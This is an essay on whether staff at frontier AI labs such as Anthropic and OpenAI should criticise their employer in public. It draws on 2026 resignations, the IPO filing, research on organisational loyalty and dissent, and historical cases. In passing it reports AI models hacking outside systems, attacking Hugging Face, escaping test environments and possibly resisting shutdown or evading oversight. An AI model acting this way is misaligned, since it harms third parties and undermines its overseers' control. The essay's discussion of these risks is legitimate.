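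People who have worked at two labs can compare them directly. Jacob Coxon did so in Anthropic's favour while resigning from it, when he had little reason to flatter the company. But staff who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic are not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. Many left because they disliked how OpenAI was run, and they describe it to their new colleagues as it was when they left. Those who stayed at OpenAI because they were satisfied with it aren't there to give their view.

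Staff may be unable to learn some of the most important facts about their lab, because even its leaders may not know them. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements," including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. When pressed about the company's possible role, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

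### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, two well-informed people reached different verdicts on the same year of Anthropic's conduct after somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as the safety-promoting lab that was now on the defensive.

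Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei replied, asked what Anthropic even was, and listed nine things it had done, which Mowshowitz summarizes. Four were about growth and speed:

- The company had formed a team to design its own chips.
- It had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
- Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It was spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research.

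Two of the five concerned Anthropic's safety policies: the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, which contained nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. The other three concerned what it told people in Washington. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had bad goals, a letter it later walked back. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place," and had circulated the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it enormously hard for the federal government to block a model.

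Amodei answered with nine decisions from the same year that he said had hurt the company commercially. They included the support for SB 53, the safeguards against biological weapons, turning away customers under Chinese control, and holding back the Mythos model (for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility*, 2026). He also cited the company's support for chip export controls, its break with the Pentagon, its long safety reports and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these decisions far outweighed Calvin's list.

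He argued that the four charges about growth concerned ordinary business that came before his call for the industry to slow down. He said the two policy changes were necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three matters better and took responsibility for them. On the bill, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, agreed that the bar for blocking a model can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and promised to rewrite the part on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had missed the main point, which was that a company worried about catastrophe had offered such terms at all.

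Both lists contain good evidence. A company that only pretended to care about safety would be unlikely to turn down that much money, so Amodei's list is strong evidence that Anthropic's concern isn't just marketing. It is a weaker answer to Calvin, who could accept that the leaders are sincere and still think they are making AI more dangerous. Neither list mentions what the other labs did, so neither shows whether Anthropic is safer than a rival that may have increased its chip budget as much or paid for the same safeguards. Mowshowitz makes one comparison that favours Anthropic, noting that OpenAI had stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to.

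The two men disagree most about the growth. Calvin counts the computing deals against Anthropic, while Amodei's theory of a race to the top treats them as part of the safety strategy. An employee who accepts the theory can't use the company's expansion to test whether it is still the safer lab, because it would be buying chips whether or not it had abandoned its mission. She needs to look at decisions where safety and staying ahead conflict.

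One such decision came in November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to improve future models. He argued that the size of the risk depends on choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compared it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. His objection is serious for someone asking whether Anthropic is safe enough, but someone asking only whether it is safer than its rivals would count even two weeks in its favour if the rivals had offered nothing similar.

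### How a low opinion of rivals protects itself

In a letter, Shaya Zarkesh explains how people inside Anthropic might lose the ability to make this comparison fairly. Zarkesh argues that once people accept the altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead, they find it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh adds that a large part of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. This gives the company a reason to go on distrusting its competitors, above all OpenAI and Sam Altman, because its people would find their own speed harder to justify if they came to think better of OpenAI.

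Zarkesh thinks the same thing happens to individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. As Zarkesh saw competitors come to share Anthropic's worries about AI and became less cynical about them, that possibility became harder to dismiss and Zarkesh's self-image became less comfortable. Intelligent, well-meaning colleagues didn't help, because they had the same biases. Zarkesh had doubts while at Anthropic but recognized the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

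In the letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents on safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. Zarkesh also praises the company for letting outside evaluators work inside it, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and is confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But Zarkesh writes that Anthropic sped up the race, both directly and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its hostility to competitors and to China got in the way of cooperation. Zarkesh was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and left partly for that reason.

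An incentive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. Anthropic's staff would have the same incentive to think OpenAI was reckless if it really were. OpenAI's staff presumably have a matching reason to think of Anthropic as self-righteous. Zarkesh's change of mind isn't neutral either, since someone who has just given up a job would like to think that leaving was right, and people at other labs will naturally describe themselves as concerned about safety when a former competitor asks. The letter does establish, from someone who was there, that a thoughtful employee could hold the belief for nearly two years without noticing how much depended on it.

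When Zarkesh wrote, OpenAI had just published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed using it as a basis for agreed limits on AI progress. Zarkesh called this a true olive branch, because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. But Zarkesh worried that Anthropic would struggle to extend the same trust, that it could find reasonable arguments against almost any scheme, and that even its own staff might be unable to separate those arguments from the company's interests.

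On December 4 Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The offer counts against the prediction. The objections fit it, but they may also be correct, since Zarkesh had already called the measure a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do and thought OpenAI might favour it for competitive reasons. An outsider can't yet tell whether Anthropic was protecting its position or pointing out a real flaw. There will be better evidence once somebody proposes a better measure under which Anthropic would also lose its lead, and Anthropic responds.

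### Research on loyal employees

Psychologists have studied milder versions of the problem at ordinary workplaces. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell surveyed employees in two field studies about things they would do to help their employer, such as exaggerating its products' quality or concealing damaging information from the public. They also measured how strongly people identified with the organization, meaning how far they felt its successes and failures as their own. The results supported a link between stronger identification and more willingness to do these things only among people who also believed strongly in returning favours. The researchers had expected the link to hold for employees in general.

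The finding is relevant to labs, where many employees are grateful for interesting work, colleagues they admire and high pay. But the surveys recorded what people said they would do, and they can't show that identification caused the willingness. This questionnaire also classes concealing damaging information from the public as unethical, while the questionnaire on silence classes refusing to divulge information that might harm the organization as prosocial. The researcher who deleted her draft could agree with both statements and be rated unethical on one scale and prosocial on the other for the same act, and neither rating would show whether she was right.

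Research on charities is closer to the labs' situation, because charity staff usually believe in the cause. For *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior*, Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in non-governmental organizations. They described an "NGO halo effect", in which an organization's good reputation helps its staff behave badly or overlook misconduct. Some justified misconduct by the good it served. Others felt morally superior to outsiders, which is close to what Zarkesh describes, or naively assumed that good people like their colleagues wouldn't do such things. Interviews are a good way to learn how people explain misconduct to themselves, but they can't show whether it is more common in charities than in banks.

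Other evidence suggests that mission loyalty could produce more objections at a lab. The psychologist Dominic Packer argued that people who care most about a group have the most reason to object when they think it is harming itself, while those who care less can stay quiet or leave. In *Avoiding Groupthink* (2009), he found that strongly identified members were willing to dissent about problems they thought affected the whole group, while weakly identified members remained silent. The high share of Anthropic employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would fit this finding, though they weren't criticizing their employer and their chief executive had signed too.

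The two lines of research can be reconciled, because a devoted member who objects to practices she thinks harm the group may also hide problems if she thinks exposing them would harm it. The researcher with the unfinished test did both in one afternoon when she wrote her manager a frank message and deleted the post. If this pattern is common, a lab's staff could argue vigorously with each other, almost never criticize the lab publicly, and sincerely believe that it is open.

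None of these researchers studied AI labs, which differ from ordinary workplaces in ways that could make the effects stronger or weaker. Lab staff often care more about the cause than about the company, own shares that may be worth a fortune, and think the stakes include human extinction. A useful study would show lab employees the same decision, such as releasing a model before finishing a test, and tell half of them that their own lab had made it and the other half that a rival had. If the first group judged it much more kindly, outsiders would have reason to discount what staff say about which lab is safer.

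An employee can roughly test her own judgment. Four leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, weakened their promises to pause. She can ask whether she saw OpenAI's change as reckless and Anthropic's as honest about hard constraints and, if so, what she knew about either company that justified the difference. She might have a good answer, since Anthropic explained its change at length and promised regular Risk Reports in return. If she doesn't, she should lower her estimate of how much safer her lab is before using that estimate to decide whether to post criticism.

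## Whether public criticism hurts the lab or helps its opponents

Even an employee who is sure that her lab is much safer has reason to keep quiet only if her criticism could weaken its position against competitors. Nobody has measured how much public criticism from a lab's own staff does this, but events at Anthropic in September 2026 provide a rough test. A researcher resigned, said the company was gambling with people's lives, and drew an enormous audience ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

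### What Jacob Coxon said

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On September 8 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake for civilization. He thought Anthropic's staff understood this well but raced anyway because they expected no other company to act as responsibly as theirs, and he saw this belief in a safer lab as part of the problem.

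Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who sounded measured in the press told him privately that they were afraid. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged researchers at other labs to think about whether to keep their heads down. His argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but never fake. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

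The next day Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared that racing would lead it to skip steps in its oversight. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic, which helped people justify pushing ahead. So he accused Anthropic of taking part in a reckless race but said he had not seen it do what the researcher with the deleted draft had seen at her lab, a distinction his first post did not make.

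Critics attacked Coxon for having spent so little time at Anthropic. He said he had been there four months. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined only in July and mentions critics who put his time there at six weeks. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which could have looked like a motive for attacking its main rival, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts. A researcher with three years at Anthropic and a specific complaint would have been much harder to dismiss.

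The posts had more than 100 million views by the next morning. By September 13 the first one had 169 million, by paddo's count, compared with about 6 million for the post announcing safety researcher Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read it. Some of the reach came from preparation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the posts went up, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared them within 15 minutes. Sceptics saw this as a sign of a campaign, though people who resign with a message often brief a newspaper beforehand.

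### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), replied that Coxon was right and that staff really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," and was not clearly on track to get one.

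Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. According to paddo, citing Fortune, Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, both called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

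Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed the danger, so their replies are more warnings about AI in general than criticism of their employer. Neither wrote that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. But Hubinger's remark about the missing plan does concern Anthropic, and a cautious communications team would want to remove it. The phrase "broadly accurate" is even stronger criticism if Benton and Marks meant it to cover the charge of irresponsibility as well as the danger.

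For someone who wants to stay in her job, these replies are better evidence than the resignation. Coxon had no influence left to lose, whereas the three who answered him still worked at Anthropic. The Google DeepMind researcher who defended restraint had predicted that colleagues would resent a public statement that anyone noticed. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. After that, it would have been awkward for anyone at the company to reproach Hubinger for saying the same thing. Outsiders can't see whether managers now listen to Hubinger a little less.

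People connected to OpenAI also issued public warnings. Julie Steele, who works on its safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official, wrote that a rapid acceleration could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control in which most people could die. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

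All this suggests that people at these two labs could, in that month, say alarming things about AI without obvious punishment. It is much weaker evidence that someone could safely describe one bad decision by a named team. Amodei could agree with Coxon about the dangers of a race without admitting that anybody at Anthropic had done anything wrong.

### Who used the warning

People who wanted stricter laws were the quickest to take up Coxon's warning. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon on September 9 and promised a bill that would temporarily halt AI development and outlaw superintelligence. In a post that Huamani quotes, he stressed that the warning came from "the very people building this technology." He was already drafting the bill, so the warning supported a position he already held. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, used the episode to promote a bill on oversight of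 advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, the politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence and noted that people disagreed about whether the warnings were real or "marketing hype" ahead of share offerings. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he thought governments should step in either way.

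An Anthropic employee might count some of these people as opponents, since a ban would stop much of the company's work. But it would stop the same work at OpenAI and Google, so it would not give another American lab the lead. Coxon himself had raised the idea of a temporary ban, so Sanders was the kind of reader he hoped for.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, could have said that even the company's own researchers called it irresponsible. Instead, in the remarks that The Next Web reports, he belittled the warning. He told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop," and described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet. He trusted markets, industry cooperation and engagement with government to deal with the harms. He also said the Defense Department had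 moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, but it had begun that move because of the dispute in February.

People who hold back criticism of a lab are afraid that its opponents will use it. David Sacks, a powerful critic of Anthropic who chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, used a former employee's words to try to block the company's public offering, the largest fundraising in its history. He wrote that the offering had to be paused until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower." Anthropic declined to comment on his post, and the offering went ahead.

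Sacks had little to investigate, because Coxon had not alleged any hidden fact. An investigator could hardly establish whether a company is gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic was about to tell investors much the same thing in its own filing. If Coxon had instead written that an announcement misled the public about a safety test, Sacks could have investigated that claim, and investors would have had reason to ask what else was untrue. The researcher's draft could therefore have been more useful to an opponent than a post with 169 million views.

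Other critics called the warnings marketing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports their charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Coxon had denied in his posts that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, raised an objection that didn't depend on the labs' motives. He said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way AI would kill every human.

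The accusation of marketing is most plausible when it is made against grand statements about how powerful AI is becoming. It would make no sense against the researcher's post, because a company would not promote itself by saying it left a safety test unfinished.

### What happened to Anthropic afterwards

Investors showed no sign of having been put off. On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reported that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The $81.3 billion it raised was a record, and the shares rose on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The last private round, around the end of May, had valued the company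 at $965 billion.

In early September, newspapers reported that Anthropic might list as early as mid-October, at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. It listed a month after that, at a valuation a quarter lower. Public criticism may not explain the difference, because the higher figure was a rumour about an upper limit and technology shares had been volatile in the weeks before the sale. Krudy quotes an investment manager who stayed away because the price was too high and too little was known about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could fend off competitors. He doesn't mention resignations or safety.

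Share prices are also a poor measure of the harm that mission-minded staff worry about. An investor who hears that a company's own scientists find its product frighteningly powerful may want to buy more shares.

Revenue is a little more informative, since customers can leave. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this disappointing by the company's standards and says it had struggled relative to OpenAI. He blames its models. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Fable 5 had problems over how it retained data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Others suggested that people simply use less AI in the summer. Coxon posted on September 8, so his criticism could have affected at most the last three weeks of the quarter. Mowshowitz also reports that prediction markets marked Anthropic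 down by about 4% when the revenue figure came out, and that the drop was small because traders already knew about the weak patch. Ordinary business news like this visibly moves expectations, and nobody has pointed to a similar drop after September 8.

The effect on hiring matters most to the argument and is the hardest to observe. Total headcount would not reveal it, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can fill its positions even if some of the best candidates stay away. To detect it, you would need to know which researchers declined an offer that autumn and why, and companies don't usually publish that.

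OpenAI's history gives some indirect evidence. Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff, and that most had been aimed at OpenAI. Leike said on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic the same month. After years of such criticism, OpenAI was still at the frontier and was preparing its own share offering at a reported valuation of more than $1 trillion. Stratechery observed that it had also lost a lot of talent to Anthropic. Criticism may have sped up those departures, but people like Leike spoke out and left for the same reasons, so many would probably have gone anyway. A researcher who had heard the complaints from friends also would not have needed to read them on X.

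### Whether the posts changed policy

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier." It opens with two worries that Coxon had also raised: AI systems that build better AI systems, including at Anthropic, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon and that the agreement changed nothing.

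Judging by the following months, that is too harsh. Anthropic did let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in November it announced the 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. But it is fair about the main direction. In the S-1, which a US company files before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic would host the evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. He also interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Coxon had resigned over that kind of reasoning seven weeks earlier.

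Even the change that did happen is hard to credit to him. Amodei could have drafted the essay in four days, but paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives, which probably took longer to arrange. A good deal else was going on as well:

- Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, and both had paused some evaluations.
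- More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier."
- On September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured binding rules for every company.
- On September 8, hours before Coxon's posts, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, and said it had begun training a much more powerful one on August 28.
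- That week the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.
- President Trump mocked Amodei in a post as a "perfect little angel," and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of the company.

Several of these events would have pushed Anthropic towards a public commitment to slow down even if Coxon had not resigned. The court ruling and Trump's hostility could have hurt its business anyway. Because all of these events happened within a few weeks of one another, we could learn almost nothing by comparing Anthropic's revenue or job applications before and after September 8.

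Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI wouldn't settle the question either. Coxon criticized both companies in the same sentence, so if he damaged them equally, neither would have fallen behind the other, however much harm he did. September 2026 is therefore a weak test of whether criticism sets a lab back against its closest rival, though it illustrates how a critic can avoid that by criticizing both. A better test would need an employee who criticized only one lab, in a month with little other news, and daily figures on that lab's job applicants and customers before and after.

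The episode does make it unlikely that one person's public criticism has large and immediate effects on a frontier lab's ability to raise money. In the invented numbers used earlier, a post that lowered a lab's chance of leading by half a percentage point was enough to make silence the better choice. A little-noticed post about one test probably wouldn't lower it that much through investors, since Coxon's had no visible effect on them. It could still do so through an official with the power to shut a product down, as in June.

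### What Anthropic told investors about the risk

If public criticism from employees were a serious commercial danger, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have listed it in the S-1, filed seven weeks after Coxon's posts. The day after Coxon's interview, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question of how the lawyers would describe the risk that the company might end civilization.

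The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to more than 90 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The dangers Mills highlights include models that resist shutdown or evade oversight, huge commitments to buy computing power, and models advancing faster than safety measures, but not criticism by staff.

The closest passage in Anthropic's filing concerns politics. The company wrote that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives" had attracted criticism from influential political figures, as Stanciuc quotes from Politico. It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic therefore regards some public speech by its people as a business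 risk, but the only people it mentions are executives. Nolan's account of the filing notes that Anthropic also conceded that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization," which presents the staff's worry as a fact that investors should know about.

The document runs to some 300 pages and also has plenty of general language about reputation, which a lawyer could later argue covers almost anything an employee said. The omission is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic thinks its leaders' opinions about AI policy are more likely to get it into trouble than its researchers' complaints. After describing that trouble at length, the company told investors that it expected to keep speaking out. Its leaders evidently think that saying what they believe is worth some political backlash. An employee could ask why the same reasoning should not apply to her, although the leaders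 would answer that their statements advance the company's cause and hers would embarrass it.

### Mrinank Sharma's guarded letter

Seven months before Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, left publicly without accusing anyone. Sharma, who led work on safeguards, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on February 9, 2026. He thanked them for their kindness and integrity and listed his work there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organization, where there were pressures to "set aside what matters most." He planned to move back to Britain, write, and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

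South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) observes that the letter contains no concrete allegation, and that readers read into it whatever they already believed. The next day Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had promised such reports months earlier, when it launched the previous model. Many people still inferred that the company had hurried out the report to reassure everyone after a safety leader quit, but no evidence supports this.

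Sharma's post got about a million views, so it presumably did less damage than Coxon's could have. But its vagueness did not protect the company from suspicion, because readers could imagine what the pressures were and what his colleagues had set aside. Coxon was much angrier, but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which the company could quote in its defence. If the researcher with the deleted draft ever leaves, a letter saying only that she struggled to live by her values might lead people to suspect something worse than an unfinished test.

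Sharma's letter was also less useful to anyone trying to improve the company, because it didn't name a pressure that a manager could correct or a regulator could ask about.

### Sam Altman's complaint about Helen Toner

OpenAI's chief executive made the argument for restraint in public criticism in 2023, when many people still saw OpenAI as a responsible developer. That October Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member who worked at a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* with two co-authors. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable by taking steps that would hurt them if they were insincere. It said that the release of ChatGPT had apparently spurred other companies to cut corners, and it praised Anthropic for holding back an early version of Claude.

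Metz, Mickle and Isaac (2023) reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* that Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper and told colleagues it was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He thought any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether to remove her. Within weeks, the board had dismissed Altman, most of the staff had demanded his return, and Toner had lost her seat.

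Altman had a point about the weight of a director's opinion. A regulator would take it more seriously than a stranger's, and a director also has duties to the organization that a junior engineer does not. But the commission had opened its investigation months before the paper came out, so Toner could not have caused it. The paper's few paragraphs about ChatGPT's effect on competitors also had little to do with the inquiry, which concerned how OpenAI handled personal data and whether it harmed consumers. Few people knew of the paper until reporters learned of the quarrel, so Altman's complaint probably drew more readers to it than its publication had.

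The case better supports the fear of losing influence. Toner was in a far stronger position than any employee, and the paper still turned Altman, the chief executive, against her. It is hard to say how much the paper contributed to her leaving, because the board had other disagreements with him and the failed attempt to remove him would probably have ended her time there anyway.

The paper by Toner and her co-authors made OpenAI look worse and Anthropic look better. Readers would count that as a harm or a benefit depending on which lab they thought was safer. Loyal staff at each company could have read the same paragraphs in 2023, followed the same argument, and reached opposite conclusions about whether publishing them was responsible.

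### Experiments on candour and on criticism before outsiders

No experiment has tested how an employee's criticism affects an AI lab, but two lines of research are close enough to be useful. One is about how the public responds to unwelcome facts, and the other is about how a group treats a member who airs them.

During the Covid pandemic, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of being open about a vaccine's drawbacks, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). They ran experiments on more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark, chosen to resemble each country's population. Some participants read a vague, reassuring description of a vaccine, while others read an open description of a vaccine whose features were either good or bad.

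People who read an open description of the vaccine's bad features became less willing to take it, as a defender of restraint would predict, but they also trusted the health authorities more. The vague description did not make people more willing to be vaccinated either, and it lowered their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

If AI customers behave similarly, a lab that admitted a test was unfinished would lose some sales, but customers would be more likely to believe it the next time it said a test was complete. Trust matters a lot to a lab whose strategy depends on persuading governments and competitors to follow its example.

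But the health authorities in the experiment were disclosing their own bad news. When an employee discloses it against the company's wishes, readers may trust her and distrust the company, which hadn't disclosed it. The results therefore support the lab correcting its own announcement more than they support the researcher doing so. They also come from people who read a short text about a vaccine and answered questions straight afterwards, so they can't show how long either effect lasts or what a business customer with a contract would do.

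Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2005) studied the other audience, the critic's own group, in *Keeping It In-House*. Hornsey's earlier experiments had found that people accept criticism of their group more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider who uses the same words. The 2005 paper shows that this tolerance depends partly on who is listening, since members reacted worse when a fellow member criticized the group in front of outsiders than when the criticism stayed within the group.

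This supports the DeepMind researcher's worry that public critics annoy their colleagues. It isn't evidence about whether the criticism harms the group, because Hornsey and his colleagues measured how people felt about the critic. Those people had also only read about the critic, whereas the researcher's colleagues have worked with her for years and may know that the test was unfinished. Some of them might be angry that she told outsiders and still think she was right about the release, and others might be relieved that somebody had said it. When a colleague criticized their company before an audience of millions, Hubinger, Marks and Benton, at least, agreed with him in front of the same audience.

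## Whether objections made inside get results

An employee who keeps quiet in public to protect her inside influence expects to use that influence later to change something. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (James Thomson, 1968) describes American officials who expected the same during the Vietnam War. Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, shared many of the doubts he wrote about, so his article is partly a confession.

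### The effectiveness trap

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness," a mysterious mixture of training, style and connections. The worst thing colleagues could whisper about him was that he was beginning to lose it. To keep it he had to choose his fights, and in front of powerful people he was nearly always tempted to give way on one issue so that he would have influence on the next. This habit stopped officials from speaking plainly in meetings and from resigning to take their objections to the public. Thomson saw it even in rich and famous men whose place in history was already secure, so fear for their careers can't have been the whole explanation; they also didn't want to lose their connection with power.

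This reasoning gives an official no point at which to stop waiting, because there is always a later issue. Waiting also makes the eventual objection less likely to work. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that the stake grows with each decision that follows. An adviser might have changed a confident man's mind early on, but later the adviser would be asking him to repudiate years of his own choices.

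In Thomson's view, the last and most important chance to get out of Vietnam came in the summer of 1964, when President Johnson told his chief advisers to prepare every option for him to consider after the election. They gave him three, but bombing North Vietnam was the only one he could seriously choose, and all his trusted counselors agreed on it. This was probably the right moment for any adviser who had been saving his influence to use it.

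The researcher who deleted her draft avoided half of the trap by telling her manager exactly what she thought. But Thomson believed that the government could neutralize frank objectors too, through what he called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to speak his piece. The escalation continued, and Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admitted that being called his own boss's "favorite dove" gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

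The doubters were also useful for public relations, because they could talk to other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working time answering important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. He had orders to keep them away from policymakers. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

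Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the fall of 1966. This is the best reply to Thomson in defense of staying, because slowing a disaster does a lot of good even if nobody stops it. But Ball kept speaking up, so if he did slow the war down, his example supports objecting inside the organization, not staying silent now in order to be heard later.

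Thomson also wrote about this war because it was going badly. If officials had quietly talked a president out of some other war, nobody would have written a similar article about it. His account shows convincingly how officials can save their influence and never use it, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### Non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two disputes over exit contracts in 2024 offer evidence on whether pressure from inside or outside came first. In mid-May, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. Sam Altman replied that he hadn't known about the threat, that the company had never carried it out, and that a team had been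 fixing the exit paperwork for about a month. Within a week of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the promise was mutual.

If Altman was right about the timing, someone at OpenAI noticed the problem before the public did. But people who had already signed remained bound until the story came out.

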